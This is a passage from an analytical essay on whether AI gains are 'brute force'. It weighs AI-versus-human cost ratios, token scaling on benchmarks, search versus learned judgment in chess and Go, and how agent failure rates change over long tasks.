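| AISI, if tokens grow as time to the power 0.7–1.0 | 5 to 10 times as many | halves or stays the same |
| AISI, if time grows as tokens to the power 0.7–1.0 | 10 to 27 times as many | stays the same or rises up to 2.7-fold |
| *Think Fast* | about 15 times as many | rises 1.5-fold |
| *Project Euler*, most models | fewer than 10 times as many | falls |

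None of these estimates is close to Series B, where costs grow as the square of task length. But they mostly describe tasks that models can already do. The Project Euler result includes only problems that a model solves fairly reliably, and the problems these models solve half the time take people at most a few hours. AISI's points cover only the cheapest successes. Greenblatt expects a roughly constant ratio in this range, while Ord is concerned with tasks at the limit of what models can do.

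Some evidence suggests that returns worsen near the limit of what models can do. When AISI raised the budget on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of tasks that the leading models completed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. The budget grew 20-fold and task length 7-fold, so the tokens available per hour of human work almost tripled. These budgets are caps, and easier tasks finish well below them, so the average number of tokens used per hour of human work must have risen by less.

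*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored their work in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Taking the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because a side that makes ten times as many attempts as the other is ten times as likely to produce the best one.

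The agents kept improving throughout, but their gains slowed at larger budgets and eventually offered no lasting advantage over repeated attempts. This supports the idea, shared by Ord and Greenblatt, that an efficient range comes before an inefficient one. The comparison doesn't include the price of human labour, so it can't show whether the newest models leave the efficient range at a higher or lower cost relative to people.

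The same limitation applies to Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), which compares public benchmark results by half-year of release. Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period. The number of tokens used to reach the best score generally rose over time, so newer models could benefit from larger token budgets, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

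### Measuring the ratio directly

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year, but that the cost of running benchmarks with frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Greenblatt's point about larger tasks doesn't explain this increase. When a benchmark's questions stay the same, so does the human cost of answering them, so a higher bill for the model means a higher cost relative to human labour. But the model's cost may have started at a tiny fraction of a person's fee, and a better model's bill also covers harder questions that earlier models got wrong.

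In June 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called on developers to publish scores against cost instead of a single number. The ARC results show why this would help. Between the launch of the o3 preview and GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3, the ratio of AI cost to human cost fell about 45-fold measured from o3's 1,024-sample setting, but rose about fourfold measured from its six-sample setting.

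Curves of score against cost would still lack a human curve for comparison. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents, METR describes several metrics that include one. The simplest is the inverse of the cost ratio: what people need to spend to reach a given score, divided by what the agent needs to spend. Another, the expenditure horizon, is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. METR assumes that on most current tasks agents outperform people at small budgets but fall behind them at large ones.

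The expenditure horizon would be particularly useful for this dispute. Suppose a model's time horizon grows from 2 hours to 16, which raises the cost of hiring an engineer for its longest tasks from $240 to $1,920. If the expenditure horizon also rises about eightfold, the model has become competitive with people on larger jobs, as Greenblatt expects. If it barely rises, the model can do the longer tasks only at a higher cost than people, as Ord fears. The expenditure horizon stops working once agents are better than people at every budget, but the cost ratio would still measure their advantage.

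To decide between Ord and Greenblatt, METR or another evaluator would have to run each leading model, at its launch prices, on tasks up to the longest it can do. Each budget would need its own runs, and the evaluator would have to tell the agent its budget in advance because, as METR notes, people and agents may work differently when they expect less time. The evaluator would then divide the cost per success, including the cost of failed runs, by what it paid people to do the same tasks. Ord is right about the trend if this ratio, measured at each model's time horizon, rises from one release to the next, and Greenblatt is right if it stays level or falls.

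Even that result would depend on valuing the work at an engineer's hourly wage. A reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* doubted that a task twice as long is always twice as valuable. If customers will pay a premium for a large project finished without supervision, they may accept a rising cost ratio for some time. They may also pay more than a person would charge when they need the result overnight or can't find anyone to hire.

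## What cheaper computation does to the objection

Even if AI keeps getting cheaper relative to human labour, people may still call a result like o3's "only brute force". They can mean at least three different things by it:

- The result costs too much to be useful.
- Needing so much computation shows that the system has no insight into the problem.
- The method will fail on other kinds of task.

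The complaint about cost is the easiest to test against falling prices. The price of matching o3 on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about 900 times a person's fee to about a tenth of it in little more than a year. Anyone who dismissed the result in December 2024 as too expensive to use was right only for a short time. The same complaint can apply to each new ability, since new abilities tend to be expensive at first. It also still applies wherever people have to check the output, because cheaper computation doesn't reduce their wages.

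A lower price may or may not answer the objection about insight, depending on why the price fell. Suppose a program solves a puzzle by trying a million rules, at a cost of $10. If chips become 100 times cheaper, it tries the same million rules for ten cents, with no more insight than before. If a new version finds the answer after 10,000 rules on the old chips, the cost also drops to ten cents. But this version must be better at choosing which rules to try, so it relies less on brute force.

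Most of the fall in cost on ARC-AGI-1 came from using fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro matched o3 with about 800 times fewer tokens, while a year of falling chip prices would have cut the cost by a factor of only 1.4. This is good evidence that the newer model searches less, but it doesn't show that o3 had any insight in 2024. Some of the work may also have moved into training, so testing the newer model on unfamiliar problems is the only way to tell whether its quick answers reflect understanding or practice.

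Cheaper computation does not change the kind of test needed to find out whether a method will fail on other tasks. A system that needs a test suite to recognise a right answer still needs one when each attempt costs a cent. Cheaper computation can help indirectly by letting developers train on more kinds of task, but that produces a different system, which has to be tested on new tasks.

### What a tenfold price cut buys

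Even the objection about cost can still hold after a large fall in prices, because the cost of some methods rises very quickly as problems get harder. The standard example is a game program that searches every possible sequence of moves. If there are b options at each move and the program looks d moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, it has to examine b^d sequences. With a budget of N sequences, it can look log(N) / log(b) moves ahead. A tenfold price cut multiplies N by ten, which adds 1 / log10(b) moves.

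| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Typical options per move | 35 | 250 |
| Extra moves from a tenfold price cut | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Extra moves with ideal pruning | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| Price cut needed for one extra move, without pruning | 35-fold | 250-fold |
| Time for this at a 30% annual fall in chip prices | 10 years | about 15 years |

Pruning means skipping sequences that cannot change the decision. If the opponent has one reply that wins your queen, you can reject the move without looking at the other replies. A program that always examined the best moves first would need to search only about b^(d/2) sequences, so it could search twice as many moves ahead for the same money. Each extra move would still multiply the cost by about 6 in chess and 16 in Go.

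### Chess, where search was enough

Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, which by the formula is enough to look just under seven moves ahead without pruning and nearly 14 with ideal pruning.

Brute-force search was enough to beat the world chess champion because a program can judge a position fairly well by simple rules, such as counting the pieces. Deep Blue also had a good deal of chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built it, credit its success partly to a complex evaluation function (the formula that scores a position), a database of grandmaster games, and a method for searching some lines more deeply than others.

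Later programs needed far less hardware. Gwern, a writer who collects examples of software speed-ups, cites an estimate by Hippke that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer could have beaten the world champion. Hippke limited how many positions the Stockfish program could examine, to imitate slower machines. The 1994 desktop would have examined perhaps a few thousand positions a second, tens of thousands of times fewer than Deep Blue. Hippke calls this a "hardware overhang", meaning the hardware was already good enough and only the software was missing.

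Hippke also compared two versions of Stockfish in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, processors costing under $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running the program. Together, the two improvements cut the cost of a given playing strength about 256-fold, or by half every year, and software contributed more than hardware. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the figures may differ for longer games.

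Part of the software gain came from better judgment, since Stockfish 13 evaluates positions with a small neural network that Stockfish 3 lacked. But a programmer can also save computation by storing the board more compactly, which adds nothing to the program's understanding of chess. Using fewer processor operations is therefore weaker evidence of insight than needing to examine fewer positions.

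Besides chess, software has also mattered this much in SAT solving, the search for true and false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Gwern cites a study that found new software on old computers beat old software on new ones, although software and hardware had contributed nearly equally since 2000.

### Strong chess with almost no search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, went further and removed nearly all of the search. They had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken a single processor 24 years. They then trained a neural network to predict the scores. During play, the network scores each legal move once, usually about 30 in all, and picks the best.

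This network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorised positions can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. The network also solved 95% of a set of chess puzzles, fewer than 2% of which started from positions in the training data.

The model was much weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2299 compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. When it was winning easily, it could switch back and forth between several good moves, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among them.

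Most of the computation had moved from playing to training. The network learned from Stockfish's search which moves were promising, so it could play without brute force. So although brute-force search has no insight itself, its results can train a system that has some. This seriously weakens the inference that an ability must be shallow because producing it took a lot of computation.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched the network's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation per move, mainly by using a design suited to the board's geometry. They also describe a game in which Stockfish seemed to be winning easily, but its opponent had built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as all but won, and it continued to do so for over 100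 moves. Monroe and Chalmers's network, without any search, assigned a 76% chance to a draw and strongly favored the only move that secured it. By the earlier formula, ten times as much computation would have let Stockfish search only about one move further, which does not help when it misjudges a position that can last for a hundred moves.

Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show their network at its best, and search remains very valuable overall. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, one network from the Leela Chess Zero project was rated 2292 when it played its preferred move without searching and 2858 when it searched. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. It reports no language model that reached competition strength by reasoning in words.

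Chess also provides a direct test of whether search transfers worse than learned judgment. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best moves and then tested it on unfamiliar boards. One test used Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The network made legal moves in 96% of these starting positions, so it had learned much more than stock openings. But it chose Stockfish's top move only 23% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary positions. Part of this drop is harmless, because an opening position often has several good moves. In complete games of Chess960, the network was weaker than programs that search.

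In this case, the method closer to brute force transferred better. A searching program works from the rules, which are the same wherever the pieces start. It is weaker when the goal changes. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, because it plays for checkmate and Black has to capture all of White's pieces and pawns to win. Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version that programmers had adapted for such variants. Heavy search therefore doesn't always generalise badly, and how well it does depends on which parts of the task change.

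### Go, where search was not enough

Programs that searched the way Deep Blue did remained weak at Go for decades, partly because Go has more possible moves per turn than chess. Without pruning, Deep Blue's 36 billion positions would cover only 4.4 moves in Go. Looking as far ahead as in chess would take about 700,000 times as much computation. If the price of computation fell 30% a year, it would take about 38 years to offset that increase.

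Even a program that looked seven moves ahead would probably not have been a strong Go player, because the more serious difficulty was judging the positions at the end of each sequence. Looking ahead helps very little if the program can't tell a good position from a bad one. All stones in Go are alike, so counting them is a poor way to tell who is ahead, and whether a group survives can depend on a fight that ends dozens of moves later.

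Progress in Go came from better ways to judge positions. In the mid-2000s, programs began to judge a position by playing the game out from it many times with largely random moves and counting the wins, which brought them to the level of strong amateurs. Then AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It still searched, but it used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was winning.

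Cheap computation mattered a great deal because training those networks took a lot of it. This history fits Sutton's argument that search and learning both benefit from more computation. But keeping the chess method and waiting for cheaper chips would have taken much longer. Learned judgment also has gaps, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, and extra search did not reliably fill them.

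### Agents that fail at a steady rate

The computation needed to retry a long task until it succeeds can grow in the same way as the computation needed to look ahead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and the agent had to get every one right. METR's time horizon would then work like a radioactive half-life. An agent would succeed half the time on a task as long as its time horizon, a quarter of the time on a task twice that long, and an eighth of the time on a task three times that long.

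On this model, a task of n horizons takes 2^n attempts on average, so a task of ten horizons takes 1,024. If the price of compute falls tenfold, the same budget covers ten times as many attempts, which is enough for a task log2(10), or about 3.3, horizons longer.

Suppose each attempt costs 1% of what a person would charge for the same task. The agent breaks even with a person at 100 attempts, on tasks 6.6 horizons long. If the price fell by 90%, it would break even at 1,000 attempts, on tasks 10 horizons long. If developers instead doubled the horizon and left the price alone, the agent would break even on tasks 13.3 times as long as the old horizon. Under these assumptions, doubling the horizon increases the break-even task length more than cutting the price by 90% does.

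Retrying on this scale also needs an almost perfect verifier, or false passes will far outnumber the rare successes. Human verifiers would be very expensive. If the horizon is two hours, a ten-horizon task takes a person 20 hours. Checking each of 1,024 attempts for ten minutes would take about 170 hours, and cheaper computation would not reduce that.

Reliable checks along the way would help far more than cheaper compute. Suppose the agent could divide the ten-horizon task into ten stages and confirm each one before starting the next. Each stage would take two attempts on average, so the whole task would take 20 stage-length attempts instead of 1,024 full-length ones. Like a good evaluation function in Go, these checks would let the system abandon a bad line without following it to the end. Many long tasks lack such checks, because it may not be clear until the end whether an early design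 decision was sound.

### Whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on

Retrying long tasks would cost much less if agents became less likely to fail after surviving the early part of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, gives a hint that they do. It found that the tasks models completed with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Under the constant failure rate in Ord's model, they would be only about three times shorter. The models therefore failed more often on short tasks than Ord's model implies, as they would if much of the risk came early.

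Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as the task goes on. The chance of success on a task n times as long as the 50% time horizon becomes 0.5 to the power n^κ. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. Every model had a κ below 1. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models at the time and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall but did not have a clearly lower κ.

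This convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. The difference for long tasks is enormous:

| κ | Average attempts for a task of ten horizons | Task length for the same cost ratio after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 1,024 | 13 horizons |
| 0.9 | about 250 | 15 horizons |
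| 0.6 | 16 | 27 horizons |
| 0.37 (people) | 5 | about 110 horizons |

(The last column assumes that the cost of one attempt and a person's fee both rise in proportion to the length of the task.)

If κ is 0.6, falling prices would make a good deal of retrying affordable, but the data cannot yet support such precise predictions. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's for another seven, and the two differ widely for very long tasks and very high reliability. Ord notes that the task length for 99% reliability is one-twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's.

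A more serious problem is that averaging over different tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, as Ord had already mentioned in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 25% on ten-hour tasks and 12.5% on 20-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 25% at ten hours would give about 6% at 20 hours, so the agent seems to become more reliable over time even though its failure rate is constant within each task.

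In this example, half of the 20-hour tasks need four attempts on average and the other half need about a million. The difference matters a great deal to anyone paying for retries, who might infer from the overall success rate of 12.5% that each task needs about eight attempts.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that no curve of the kinds METR and Hamilton fitted can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Running an agent several times on the same task gives more information. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, the runs on any one task will tend to all succeed or all fail. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

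Zhao used these repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, and found no clear evidence of a fall in any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rise. These estimates depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that tasks of every length have the same mix of easy and hard cases. In METR's newer data, the evidence of a rise disappeared when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured. An apparent rise could also mean that the tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on the same job at several lengths to separate these explanations.

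Until somebody does that, it is risky to use the table's lower rows to predict what cheaper retries will achieve. If the apparent fall in failure rates comes mostly from mixing easy and hard tasks, a tenfold price cut will allow more retries on the tasks an agent can already do fairly often but produce very few successes on the rest.
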